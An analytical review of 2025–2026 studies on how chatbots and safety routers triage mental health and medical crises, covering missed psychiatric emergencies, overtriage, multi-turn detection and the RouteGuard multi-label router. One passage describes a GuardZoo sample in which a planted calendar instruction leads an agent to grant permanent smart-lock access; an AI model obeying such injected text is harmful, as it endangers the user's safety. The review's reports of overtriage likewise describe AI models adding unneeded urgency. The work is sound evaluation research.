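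Of the 786 errors, 763 were toward too much urgency. Some of this imbalance is inevitable on this scale, since nobody can undertriage a routine case. But at levels B and C, where the chatbots could have erred in either direction, every error was upward. On intermediate cases they did worse than random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time, and four chatbots got none of the 28 right. Most of the errors were by a single level, so many intermediate cases ended up at level C with the truly urgent ones. The same compression makes it hard to decide which child in behavioural crisis to see first.

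Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to overtriage more. GPT-4o caught all 28 emergencies but had the lowest overall accuracy, at 42.0%. Grok-4 had the highest, at 71.8%, and missed one emergency. A chatbot that answered "D" (emergency) every time would miss no emergencies but score 25%, so overall accuracy is a poor way to choose a safe system. Newer models were not reliably safer. In four comparisons of older and newer models, each within one model family, the change in emergency sensitivity ranged from −3.6 to +7.1 percentage points.

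These results are almost the reverse of those for ChatGPT Health, which did best on intermediate cases. The cause is unclear because the two studies covered different illnesses, and Weilnhammer and colleagues tested the underlying models without the instructions and safeguards that companies add to their apps.

The answer format seems to have mattered little in this study. When the researchers dropped the four levels and asked for one sentence of advice, the chatbots recommended immediate care in 96.2% of emergencies. Free-text answers did worst in the Macquarie replication, probably because the judges there ignored conditional advice, whereas the judge in this study scored each answer by its most urgent action.

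### The emergencies they missed

The researchers read the case, the message and the chatbot's written explanation for each of the 23 misses. They came from nine cases.

| Emergency | Main risk | Chatbots that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe panic, five days of eating too little, unsafe without supervision | Psychiatric deterioration | 7 of 15 |
| Delirium in advanced dementia, refusing food, fluids and vital medication | Psychiatric deterioration | 5 of 15 |
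| Severe dissociation, disoriented and wandering, no food for 48 hours | Psychiatric deterioration | 2 of 15 |
| Psychosis and dehydration after a six-day methamphetamine binge | Psychiatric deterioration | 2 of 15 |
| Psychosis, found wandering barefoot on a busy road | Psychiatric deterioration | 1 of 15 |
| Psychotic mania, selling off assets | Financial or reputational harm | 2 of 15 |
| Confused elderly man with hypothermia and a head injury | Inability to protect himself | 2 of 15 |
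| Depressed single parent, three children without enough food or supervision | Harm to dependants | 1 of 15 |
| Psychosis, tried to force his way into a home with a hunting knife | Violence | 1 of 14 |

Psychiatric deterioration was the main risk in 7 of the 28 emergencies but accounted for 17 of the 23 misses. The chatbots missed 16% of the trials involving those seven emergencies (17 of 105) and none of the 89 trials in which suicide was the main risk.

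In 20 of the 23 misses, the chatbot described serious decline or danger in its explanation but still chose level C, often because a familiar sign of an emergency was absent. For the patient with panic, the explanations noted the absence of a suicidal plan, psychosis or obvious medical collapse. For the single parent, the absence of any intent to self-harm was given more weight than the danger to the children. One explanation for the patient with delirium mentioned the absence of stroke or chest pain.

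The way the cases were written may have encouraged this. The instructions to GPT-5.4 called for "relevant negatives", so many messages probably stated that the person was not suicidal. That is little evidence that someone who has barely eaten for five days is safe. A model's explanation doesn't always reflect what produced its answer, so the audit can't prove that the negatives caused the misses. Rerunning the cases without those sentences would be a simple test.

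In the other three misses, the chatbot's label contradicted its written response. Llama 4 Maverick described the man with the knife as an immediate risk but chose level C. Two chatbots recommended immediate hospital care for the confused elderly man but also chose C, so a router using only the label would have missed an emergency identified in the text.

The chatbot's confidence was high in all 23 misses, so asking for it would not have helped. A list of familiar dangers would also miss some cases. For example, none of OpenAI's triggers for alerting another person clearly covers a delirious relative who refuses to drink.

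### Ranking cases and placing the cut-offs

A chatbot can choose the wrong level because it misjudges which patients are in more danger, or because it ranks them correctly but sets the thresholds between levels in the wrong places. Weilnhammer and colleagues think the second fault explains much of the overtriage. They compared each chatbot's levels with the intended ones using Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. All 15 chatbots scored between 0.785 and 0.867, but their accuracy varied much more.

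The researchers then worked out a relabelling rule for each chatbot, such as treating its "C" as a "B". The rules could merge levels but not reverse their order. They raised average accuracy from 51.4% to 68.2% on new messages that GPT-5.4 had written about the same cases, and none of the 13 chatbots still available caught fewer emergencies. The rules have not been tested on new patients, so the gain may be smaller in practice.

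*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) gives a remedy for each fault. A model that can't recognise emergencies needs better diagnostic ability. If a model recognises them but applies the wrong cut-off, developers can tell it how much worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral, or have it report a probability and set the cut-off outside the model.

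They tested this on the Mount Sinai cases, asking models for the probability of an emergency and, separately, for a recommendation. The models they highlight gave a random emergency a higher probability than a random non-emergency 95% to 99% of the time. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the emergencies were 64 variants of the same four cases. On a broader set, the range was 88% to 94%. Most models became more or less cautious as instructed, but the Claude models changed less than asked, and the smallest models barely changed when they ran without a reasoning step.

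Relabelling the missed psychiatric emergencies from C to D would also send every other level C case to the emergency department. The chatbots also seem to give some kinds of danger too little weight, since 16% of the deterioration emergencies fell below the cut-off and none of the suicidal ones did. If a badly placed cut-off were the only problem, the misses should be spread more evenly across the risks. Fixing this probably requires separate checks for the underweighted dangers.

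### When clinicians disagree about the level

All of these error rates depend on the intended level being right. To check it, 50 clinicians rated summaries of the cases, with five to eight ratings per case. Two clinicians rating the same case chose the same level only 63.1% of the time. A chatbot and a clinician agreed almost as often, 58.2% of the time on average.

The raters may not have been ideal. Only one is listed in the records as a psychiatrist, and 38 have no clear specialty listed. The raters spent less than two minutes on each case. Microsoft, which employs two of the researchers and makes the Copilot assistant, paid for the ratings.

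At least 75% of the clinicians agreed on a level in 62 cases. In 48 others they were split between two neighbouring levels, with at most one clinician outside the pair, and the remaining two cases had no clear pattern. Where the clinicians clearly agreed, scoring the chatbots against their consensus instead of the intended level reduced overtriage from 36.1% to 23.1%, so part of the apparent excess caution was due to the original labels. But undertriage of emergencies rose to 8.1% (35 of 430 trials), because the clinicians saw emergencies in five cases that the study had rated less urgent. They clearly agreed on level B for only six cases, so we know very little about how well chatbots handle intermediate urgency.

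When half the clinicians choose C and half choose D, sometimes they are filling in a missing fact differently, and the best response is to ask the patient a question. Sometimes they agree on the danger but differ in how much risk they will accept. In that case there may be no correct level, and whoever runs the service has to decide how cautious to be. Weilnhammer and colleagues accepted either level in split cases. That is a fair way to score the chatbots, but a service still has to choose between an ambulance and an appointment in two days.

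In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to mental health messages on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Their agreement was poor on every scale, with reliability between 0.087 and 0.295, where 1 is perfect. Replies about suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed.

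Much of the disagreement between psychiatrists was consistent. When one gave a reply a 4 for how well it made the chatbot's limits clear, another gave it a 2 in 96% of cases, because the second psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. Averaging the two scores gives a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's standard, and adding raters would only change the mix of standards in the average.

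But clinicians can agree much more closely. In Bentley, Belli and colleagues' *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations for safety, using a form with 30 specific items. Their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance, and all three gave the same rating 74.7% of the time. They all worked for Spring Health, which developed the test, and had trained on the form. Specific questions and shared training probably make ratings more consistent, but raters who agree can still be applying the same mistaken standard.

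A service could also record how clinicians' ratings split instead of reducing them to a single label. When clinicians are evenly divided between C and D, the case is a good candidate for a follow-up question or human review, but a label of "C" or "D" alone would not show this.

### The same patient in different words

Weilnhammer and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changed when GPT-5.4 wrote the messages instead of Claude. But both models wrote full accounts from the same facts, and nobody deliberately varied the tone.

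*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did vary it, mostly in cases of physical illness. Its September 2026 benchmark has 6,232 scenarios, including rewrites that change or remove the patient's gender, make the language more emphatic, or add hedges such as "maybe". The study collected 226,191 responses from five models and 7,356 annotations from ten physicians. The models and physicians had to answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should come in for a visit, and whether they should have a test, referral or other resource.

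On the original wording, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.11 percentage points when the language was more emphatic. The models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians.

A rewrite might accidentally change the medical facts, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. Across the four kinds of rewrite, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points on average, while the models' fell by 1.3 to 14.2 points, with GPT-4o's falling by 3.6. These are all older models, and newer ones may be more consistent.

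Physicians in this study agreed 92.7% of the time on the original wording. Agreement is easier on yes-or-no questions than on a four-level scale, and one of the two answers was correct in about 85% of cases. After correction for chance, agreement on the individual questions ranged from 0.67 to 0.79, compared with 0.50 among the clinicians who rated the psychiatric cases.

Rewording a message could lead the models to recommend either less care or more. One cancer patient reported a week of difficulty and pain when swallowing. In the rewritten message, the patient reported "some difficulty" and asked whether it was "likely" a side effect, and four of the five models stopped recommending a visit or any tests. When hedges were added to a message about stomach pain, all five models began recommending tests or other resources that the physicians thought unnecessary.

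## When the opening complaint fixes the label

Weilnhammer and colleagues gave each chatbot every relevant fact in one long message, but nurses and chat services usually get the facts a few at a time and may have to act before they have them all. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that language models generally didn't improve their triage decisions as a conversation went on.

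### Six models at five points in a conversation

The researchers took 425 real emergency department records, spread almost evenly over the five ESI levels, and used language models to turn each one into a conversation between a nurse and a patient. Two emergency clinicians wrote another 50 conversations. Six models received the ESI rules and chose a level five times, first after the opening four turns, which cover the patient's main complaint, and then after each quarter of the remaining turns.

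The score is quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement with the correct levels (1 is perfect, 0 is chance). Each error is weighted by the square of its distance from the correct level, so confusing level 1 with level 5 counts 16 times as much as confusing it with level 2.

| Model | Complete record | First four turns | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.392 | 0.346 |
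| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.638 | 0.461 | 0.391 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.629 | 0.473 | 0.457 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.612 | 0.385 | 0.339 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.604 | 0.448 | 0.347 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.316 | 0.332 |

Each conversation came from one of the records, yet every model did much worse with the conversation (last column) than with the record (first column). The roughly 16 turns after the opening didn't help, though the decline over those turns is statistically clear only for the two Qwen models. Scores were higher on the clinicians' conversations, at 0.48 to 0.63 by the end, but again no model clearly improved on its first answer.

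The models mostly chose levels 2 and 3, and all six undertriaged level 1 patients. Taking a vote among them would not fix this, because they agreed with each other more than with the correct levels.

In another experiment, the models could commit to a level at any of the five points or wait for more information. Most tended to commit a quarter or halfway through the remaining turns. Three clinicians who did the same task on 50 of the simulated conversations generally waited longer and scored 0.887 to 0.943, while the best model scored 0.295.

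That gap may be somewhat exaggerated. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, scored at least 0.457 at every point on the full set when it was required to answer, so the small sample or its choice of when to stop may have lowered its score in this comparison. The clinicians' scores are also surprisingly high, given that one had only three months of emergency department experience, perhaps because simulated patients give clearer clues than real ones. But the models had the same clues, so the clinicians' scores are good evidence that the conversations contained enough information to find the right level.

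### Is the opening to blame?

Srirag and colleagues then deleted parts of the simulated conversations to see which parts mattered. Without the opening exchange, kappa fell by 0.03 to 0.21 at the first point, and they report that the effect persisted at every later point. Deleting blocks of later turns changed the scores by about 0.05 at most. They conclude that the models anchor on the chief complaint.

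The detailed figures support a weaker version of this. By the end of the conversation, deleting the opening lowered the scores of Claude, GPT and the larger Gemma model by only 0.01 to 0.02, and those of the other three by 0.04 to 0.09. Later turns probably repeat or imply much of the complaint. On the clinicians' conversations, deleting later turns sometimes mattered too, and in one case it lowered the smaller Gemma model's score by 0.30.

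The researchers also moved the opening exchange to the end, and the final scores returned to roughly their original level. The complaint therefore seems to have mattered because of its content rather than its position. If so, reordering the same facts wouldn't solve the problem.

The models did identify the later evidence. When Claude and GPT listed warning signs from the turns after the opening, they agreed on an average of 3.8 signs for level 1 patients and 1.8 for level 5 patients. Like the chatbots that missed psychiatric emergencies, they identified signs of danger but didn't give them enough weight.

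For the four open-weight models, the researchers could also read the probability each model gave to the correct level. It fell as the simulated conversations went on, and by the end its typical value was between a half and a sixth of what it was after the opening. This measure drops sharply when a model is confidently wrong, so some of the fall may mean that models gave even more probability to a wrong level they already rated most likely. That would still be a problem for a router that compares a probability with an escalation threshold, because a longer conversation would raise the model's confidence without improving its accuracy.

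Extended reasoning didn't help the models. It was off in the main test, which is a fair objection to that test, but with it on, all six models scored slightly lower at the end of the simulated conversations.

### A second risk mentioned late

Suppose a user begins by describing suicidal thoughts and mentions a tight chest ten messages later. If a router processes conversations the way these models did, it may detect the chest symptom and still keep the label "self-harm". This is an inference from medical triage, and it may not carry over. The models rated how urgent one patient's case was rather than identifying different kinds of risk, and a new kind of danger may stand out more than another detail about a known complaint.

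Designers can check whether the opening complaint fixes the label by writing the same conversation twice, once with the suicidal thoughts first and once with the chest pain first. They should also compare each version with one that leaves out the second risk. If the safeguards are the same with and without the second risk, disclosing it had no effect.

A router that decides message by message, as ChatGPT's did in September 2025, could avoid the problem by assessing each new message afresh. But if it ignores the earlier messages, it will miss dangers that no single message reveals.

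### Five signs, together or spread out

In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) measured how much difference this makes. They wrote a conversation in which a user asks for everyday help, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg, and added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In one version, all five signs appeared in the 21st message. In the other, they were spread over the conversation, with the last in the 21st message. Mental health support workers decided how strongly a model should respond.

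| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers expected almost the same response in both versions. Their standard was demanding, though, and GPT-5.5 at least gently suggested support in 71% of the conversations where the signs were spread out. Peart and colleagues also scored only the reply to the 21st message, so a model that had suggested help earlier got no credit. They tested the models without reasoning and without the safeguards companies add to their apps. Even so, a drop from 59% to 3% is too large to dismiss, and the Claude results show that it isn't inevitable.

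People make the same mistake when they assess incidents separately. Peart and colleagues cite a Home Office analysis of domestic homicides in which practitioners in six reviews said they might have judged the risk differently if they had considered earlier assessments together. In some of the cases, the police had assessed only the current incident.

### Scoring each message or the whole conversation

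Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, compared the alternatives directly. They wrote eight conversations in which a user's suicide risk rises over five messages, and four in which the user is very distressed but not suicidal. They gave these conversations to ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, in three formats.

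| | Latest message alone | All user messages so far, gathered into one prompt | Ordinary conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate help in time | 10 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
| Appropriate help by the third message | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| Replies that wrongly saw a suicide risk | 7 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 11 of 60 |

In ordinary conversation, the chatbots had the user's earlier messages but did little better than with the latest message alone. They did much better when the messages were gathered, perhaps partly because that format came with an instruction to consider all the information, but it also produced the most false alarms. These results are averages, and the chatbots differed widely. Doubao did far worse in ordinary conversation than with gathered messages, while ChatGPT did slightly better. These differences are rough estimates because there were only eight risk scenarios.

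Liu and colleagues tested chatbots' replies, not separate routers, but their result suggests an easy experiment for a router. The router could receive the user's messages as a list, with its instructions attached, instead of reading the conversation as it stands.

*Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation* (Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for repeating the instructions. The researchers placed statements with or without suicidal thoughts up to 200 turns into therapy transcripts and simulated conversations, then asked 49 models and eight clinicians to classify them. The models got worse when the statements appeared later in a conversation, but the clinicians didn't. Among the top models, repeating the instructions recovered most of the loss on the therapy transcripts. Eight of the nine proprietary models still outperformed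 the clinicians at 200 turns, so a decline over a long conversation doesn't necessarily make a model worse than a person.

A dedicated classifier can also detect risk reasonably well as conversations get longer. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, tested one that reads each message together with everything before it and passes anything suspicious to a slower model for a second check. The system, developed at Sword Health, caught 92% of the simulated conversations that psychologists considered risky. The researchers found no decline in longer conversations, although only 47 of the 400 had 19 turns or more.

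Its sensitivity for individual turns was only 57%. In about a third of the risky conversations, the software first flagged risk at least one turn after the psychologists did. The psychologists often disagreed about the exact turn, and the study counted a turn as risky if any of them flagged it, which makes the software look slower. A one-turn delay may not matter much when someone is gradually becoming hopeless, but it could after an overdose.

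Sometimes the evidence of risk appears late in a conversation. *SuiChat-CN* (2026), a test based on Chinese group chats, found that models recognised suicide attempts poorly from the early part of a chat and much better once they had seen most of it. A router that decides only once, near the start, would miss many of these cases however good its model was.

The system that Areias and colleagues tested can return only one label, which is "safe", "self-harm" or "harm to others". When psychologists split evenly between the two dangers, the study counted harm to others as the correct answer. We therefore can't tell from its 92% how often the system would find both. The other tests of long conversations don't settle this either, because each scenario in Peart and colleagues' study had one main theme, and the studies by Liu and colleagues and by Kalinich and colleagues looked only for suicide risk.

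OpenAI's reported 50% improvement in long conversations about suicide and self-harm is hard to interpret without a starting rate. The share of safe responses could have risen from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, and in the first case most responses would still be unsafe.

When a router scores each message separately, false alarms also add up over a conversation. If it correctly leaves alone 99% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, about 18% of harmless 20-message conversations will get at least one flag (1 − 0.99²⁰). Real errors are not independent, but they still accumulate. In Areias and colleagues' test, specificity was 96% for turns and 85% for conversations.

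Reading the whole conversation at once can instead bury one alarming sentence among many ordinary ones. A common compromise is to read only the last few messages, as *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) does to detect attempts to trick a model. The right number of messages is hard to choose. A ten-message window that includes the tight chest in message 11 would leave out the suicidal thoughts in message 1.

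A service could instead score the latest message on its own and the user's messages as a whole, and act if either score is high enough. The first check should catch the tight chest whatever came before it, and the second might catch five mild signs spread over an hour. The service would have to set both thresholds higher than if it used either check alone, or accept more false alarms.

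## RouteGuard: a router that can return several labels

RouteGuard, which Mo and colleagues published in May 2026, can send one conversation to several specialist models and return every kind of danger they detect. The system that Areias and colleagues tested, by contrast, has to choose between self-harm and harm to others even when a conversation contains both. Mo and colleagues trained and tested RouteGuard on GuardZoo, a dataset they built for the purpose.

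### What GuardZoo contains

GuardZoo has 32,460 samples from nine existing safety datasets, including single prompts, longer conversations and records of AI agents using tools. About half (16,423) are unsafe, and each of these has one or more of 15 category labels. A sample is unsafe if its content breaks a safety policy, so the term covers copyright violations as well as suicidal messages. Of the unsafe samples with only one label, about 5% are labelled self-harm or mental health crisis.

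The nine datasets used different labels, so Mo and colleagues relabelled everything. Three models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku) labelled each sample independently. If all three agreed on whether it was unsafe and on the exact categories, their answer became the final label. This settled 20,133 samples (62%), and human annotators decided the other 12,327. Mo and colleagues call the dataset human-annotated, but models alone labelled most of the samples, and any mistake that all three made remains in the dataset.

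Of the unsafe samples, 5,776 (35.17%) fall into more than one category. The share in ordinary use could be very different, because researchers built many of the source datasets to test safety software and chose their contents for that purpose.

The share also depends on how the categories are defined. In one sample, a user asks an AI agent to look up a doctor's appointment. The calendar entry contains a planted instruction to give someone permanent access to the user's smart lock, and the agent follows it. GuardZoo labels this as an agent-safety violation, a cyberattack and non-violent unethical behaviour, although it is one act with one obvious remedy. The share would have been higher if Mo and colleagues had not merged some categories that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination.

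### How often labels overlap elsewhere

Two other datasets contain messages from people in distress, which are closer to what a chat service has to handle. *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) uses posts from Reddit forums on topics such as suicide, rape and domestic violence. Mental health professionals labelled the posts with seven types of crisis. *FAIIR* (Obadinma, Lachana and colleagues, 2024) uses 703,975 text conversations from Kids Help Phone, a Canadian crisis service whose responders tag each conversation with one or more of 19 issues.

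| | Labels available | Share with two or more |
|---|---|---|
| GuardZoo, unsafe samples | 15 | 35% |
| CRADLE Bench, test posts with a crisis | 7 | 15% |
| Kids Help Phone, all conversations | 19 | 46% |

Labelling rules probably explain much of the difference. The clinicians who labelled CRADLE Bench tagged only the most severe of several closely related categories, so a rape that also involved sexual harassment got one label. Kids Help Phone's tags include anxiety, isolation and relationship problems, which often accompany a crisis but are not separate dangers. *Keyphrase Generative Representation of Youth Crisis Conversations Beyond Static Taxonomies* (Badawi, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) has since expanded the service's list to 39 labels. In its example, a conversation about bullying might be labelled emotional abuse, relationships, anxiety or stress, guilt, and depression, but the young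 person probably doesn't need a separate safeguard for each.

None of these datasets measures the share of conversations with two dangers that call for different safeguards, which would be the useful figure for a safety router. The 15% from CRADLE Bench is probably the closest, but it describes people who chose to post in forums about mental health and abuse.

### From a message to a set of labels

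RouteGuard divides GuardZoo's categories among five specialists. The harm specialist covers self-harm, mental health crises, child abuse, animal abuse, and physical harm, weapons and drugs. The cyber specialist covers cyberattacks, copyright and sensitive information. The social specialist covers hate speech, misinformation, political controversy and sexual content. Agent safety and non-violent unethical behaviour have a specialist each. (The published list leaves out terrorism and organised crime, so either the list has a slip or no specialist can report that category.)

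A conversation x goes through three steps:

1. The router reads x and returns a set of domains, R(x) ⊆ {1, …, 5}. The set can be empty, in which case no specialist sees the conversation.
2. Each chosen specialist i reads x and names the violations in its own domain, Eᵢ(x) ⊆ Dᵢ, or returns "none".
3. RouteGuard takes the union of the answers, V(x) = ⋃ Eᵢ(x) over every i in R(x). If the union is empty, the conversation counts as safe.

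Suppose a user writes that they are going to kill themselves this weekend, and asks how to break into an ex-partner's email before then. The router should return {harm, cyber}. The harm specialist then returns {self-harm}, the cyber specialist returns {cyberattack}, and the final answer is {self-harm, cyberattack}. A service could use the first label to show a crisis line and the second to refuse to help with the hacking.

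Suppose the router returns only {cyber}. The cyber specialist reads the sentence about suicide, but Mo and colleagues trained each specialist to ignore violations outside its own domain. The final answer is {cyberattack}, and the user gets a refusal with no crisis line.

Adding an unneeded domain is easier to correct than missing one. If the router adds the social domain by mistake, the social specialist can return "none", and the final answer stays the same. Such a router should therefore include a domain when in doubt.

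Detecting a danger requires both the router and the specialist to get it right. If the router picks the correct domain 90% of the time, and the specialist then names the violation 90% of the time, the system catches 81% of cases. For two dangers in different domains, it would catch both about 66% of the time if the errors were independent. (These figures are invented.)

The experiments suggest that the router matters a great deal. Mo and colleagues paired the same five specialists with four simpler routers, and the best of these scored about 12 points lower than RouteGuard on the main category measure. Since a specialist can reject a conversation sent to it by mistake, much of that gap probably came from routers failing to identify relevant domains.

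An obvious alternative is to drop the router and run all five specialists on every conversation. No domain could then be left out, although false alarms from the five detectors would add up. The computation required is a weak objection, because the specialists have 0.6 billion parameters each (the usual measure of a model's size), or 3 billion in total, while the largest router alone has 8 billion. Mo and colleagues don't report this comparison, which would have shown whether the router is needed.

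### Small gains, and a large drop on new data

The main measure is F1, which combines a system's sensitivity for a category with the share of its labels that were correct. If TP is the number of correct labels, FP the number of wrong ones and FN the number of missed cases, then

F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

A perfect F1 score is 100%. Macro F1 is the plain average of the 15 categories' scores, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. Micro F1 is calculated from all the labels pooled together, so the most common categories count most. Mo and colleagues calculated both on unsafe samples only, so neither score includes false alarms on harmless conversations.

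RouteGuard and the main competitors were trained on the same data, from seven of the nine sources. In the table, "familiar" means held-out samples from those seven sources, and "new" means samples from the other two. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters (for RouteGuard, the size of the router alone).

| | Macro F1, familiar | Micro F1, familiar | Macro F1, new | Micro F1, new |
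|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouteGuard-8B | 70.99 | 72.21 | 30.37 | 53.00 |
| RouteGuard-4B | 70.24 | 71.88 | 31.01 | 53.08 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 70.54 | 71.84 | 19.23 | 23.08 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 69.66 | 71.09 | 24.52 | 44.25 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 68.80 | 70.35 | 28.93 | 46.38 |
| GraphRouter with the same specialists | 58.66 | 66.74 | 23.84 | 38.78 |

On familiar data, RouteGuard leads the best single model by 0.45 points. Mo and colleagues fairly call the gains modest, but they give no margins of error. A few samples in a rare category could account for much of a gap this small, since only 70 samples in the whole dataset are labeled child abuse alone. RouteGuard-8B also has up to 3 billion more parameters than Qwen3Guard-8B, counting its specialists. RouteGuard-4B, which is about the same total size as Qwen3Guard-8B, scores slightly lower.

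Training on the right labels made far more difference than routing did. Qwen3Guard-8B's score on the familiar data rose from 26.63 to 70.54 after training on GuardZoo.

RouteGuard has a clearer advantage on the new sources, where it beat the best single model by about 2 points in macro F1 and nearly 7 in micro F1. But its macro F1 of 31 is still very low. A system would score 31 in a category if it found 31% of the true cases and 31% of its labels were correct. Some of the 15 categories may barely occur in the two new sources, which could lower the average, and the micro F1 of 53 suggests that RouteGuard did better on common categories. Even so, most of the new samples come from Toxic Chat, a collection of real users' queries to an open-source chatbot, so these results are probably the better guide to how RouteGuard would perform in use.

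Nearly all of RouteGuard's benefit is in identifying the type of danger. On the simpler task of detecting whether a new sample was unsafe, RouteGuard-8B had an F1 of 66.33, compared with 66.11 for LlamaGuard3-8B.

Specialisation did help within some domains. When Mo and colleagues compared models with 0.6 billion parameters, the harm specialist had a macro F1 of 78.63 on its own categories, against 73.12 for a single model covering everything. That is encouraging for self-harm and mental health crises, which both fall in the harm domain. With 8 billion parameters each, the gap shrank to about 2 points.

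### Every system could return several labels

The study compares one model with a team of models. It doesn't test label-set routing against single-label routing, because every system in the comparison could return more than one label. The single models could return any combination of categories, and the simpler routers gave each domain its own yes or no, so they could choose several specialists at once.

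Mo and colleagues also don't report separate results for the 5,776 samples with several categories, so we can't tell whether RouteGuard is better at finding a second danger or only slightly better at everything.

The dataset allows a rough calculation of how many labels a one-label limit would miss. The unsafe samples carry at least 22,199 labels (10,647 samples have one, and 5,776 have two or more). A perfect system that returned exactly one label per sample would get 16,423 of them and miss at least 26%. Its micro F1 could still be as high as 85, well above the 72 that RouteGuard achieved on familiar data, so ordinary mistakes lower the score on this benchmark more than a one-label limit would.

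That average doesn't show who is affected by the errors. Ordinary mistakes can affect anyone, but a router limited to one label misses a danger for every person who faces two, however good the model is. F1 also weights all labels equally, so among conversations with the same number of categories, missing a copyright violation lowers the score as much as missing self-harm.

A benchmark with one label per message can't detect the problem. *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for help exploiting minors in an illegal financial scheme, which a single-label dataset records only as illegal activity. A model that misses the child exploitation gets full marks, while one that names both can lose marks for a false alarm.

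Real data also has incomplete labels. Obadinma and colleagues trained software to suggest tags for Kids Help Phone conversations, and on average 58% of its tags for a conversation matched the original responder's. But when experts reviewed 40 conversations, they agreed with the software more than with the original tags. Some of its apparent false alarms were probably issues that a busy responder hadn't recorded.

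### Getting the whole set right

Byun and colleagues tested 15 models on 600 CRADLE Bench posts and counted how often each model returned exactly the same set of labels as the clinicians. Claude 4 Sonnet did so for 82.2% of posts, GPT-5 for 81.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 78.2%. A vote among these three models reached 84.5%. Here too, a system that returned only one label per post, but always a correct one, would have done better, at 89.8%, because only 61 of the 600 posts have more than one label.

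Some of the models' errors matter much more than others. The models often added the sexual harassment label to posts about rape, which breaks the clinicians' rule but would probably do the user little harm. They also applied the child abuse label too freely. When GPT-5 labelled child abuse as ongoing, it was right only 54% of the time, which could be serious if the label triggers a report to the authorities.

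One post shows how a model can miss a second danger. An 18-year-old whose abusive parents had thrown them out wrote that it was the end of their life. The clinicians recorded past child abuse and current, passive suicidal thoughts. GPT-5 identified both problems but rated the suicidal thoughts as active, meaning with a plan or clear intent. Claude rated the suicidal thoughts correctly but left out the abuse. Both answers count equally as failures, although a crisis service would probably prefer GPT-5's.

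The clinicians didn't always agree with each other either. In the last round in which two of them labelled the same posts, their label sets overlapped by 76% on average (shared labels divided by all the distinct labels the two used). Matching one final answer exactly is a demanding target when experts would often give different sets.

OpenAI used a similar measure for gpt-oss-safeguard, its model for applying a developer's written policies. In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), each model received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it was right for every policy. The 120b model was correct 46.3% of the time and the 20b model 43.6%. OpenAI's internal version scored 52.2%, and GPT-5 with reasoning scored 43.2%.

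These figures are hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't say how many policies each test included. With ten policies and independent errors, a model that judged each one correctly 92.6% of the time would score 46.3% overall. With three policies, 77.4% accuracy on each would give the same score. The score also doesn't distinguish a missed danger from a false alarm.

OpenAI warns that the model is slow and expensive to run on all content. It uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content its internal version checks. This setup has the same weakness as RouteGuard's router, since a danger that the first classifier misses may never reach the model that could have identified it.

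A classifier built for one setting can do much better. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) describes a filter from the health company Verily that caught 99% of crisis messages in Verily's own dataset, with a specificity of 99.2% and a macro F1 of 93.9% across crisis types. Yet 88 of the 898 messages it flagged as a crisis (9.8%) had at least one wrong or missing category. If the category decides who gets an alert, about one in ten flagged messages could trigger the wrong safeguard or fail to trigger a necessary one.

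### Dangers that are not on the list

Many newer classifiers can return several labels. *Opir* (2026), for instance, presents a safety model that returns a set of harm categories, which can include violence, self-harm and child safety. But a model can return only the labels its designers listed. GuardZoo, CRADLE Bench and Kids Help Phone's 19 tags all lack a category for medical emergencies, so a system trained on any of them would have no label for a tight chest.

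To avoid a fixed list of labels, Badawi and colleagues had a model write up to five short phrases about each conversation. Experts judged 81% of the phrases accurate, and some of the phrases described problems that the old labels didn't cover, such as the burden of caring for a relative. A phrase like "tight chest since afternoon" could alert a human reviewer to a danger that has no label, but it couldn't trigger a safeguard automatically unless someone had decided in advance which phrases should do so. Badawi and colleagues designed the method to summarise finished conversations, so it would need further testing before use in live ones.

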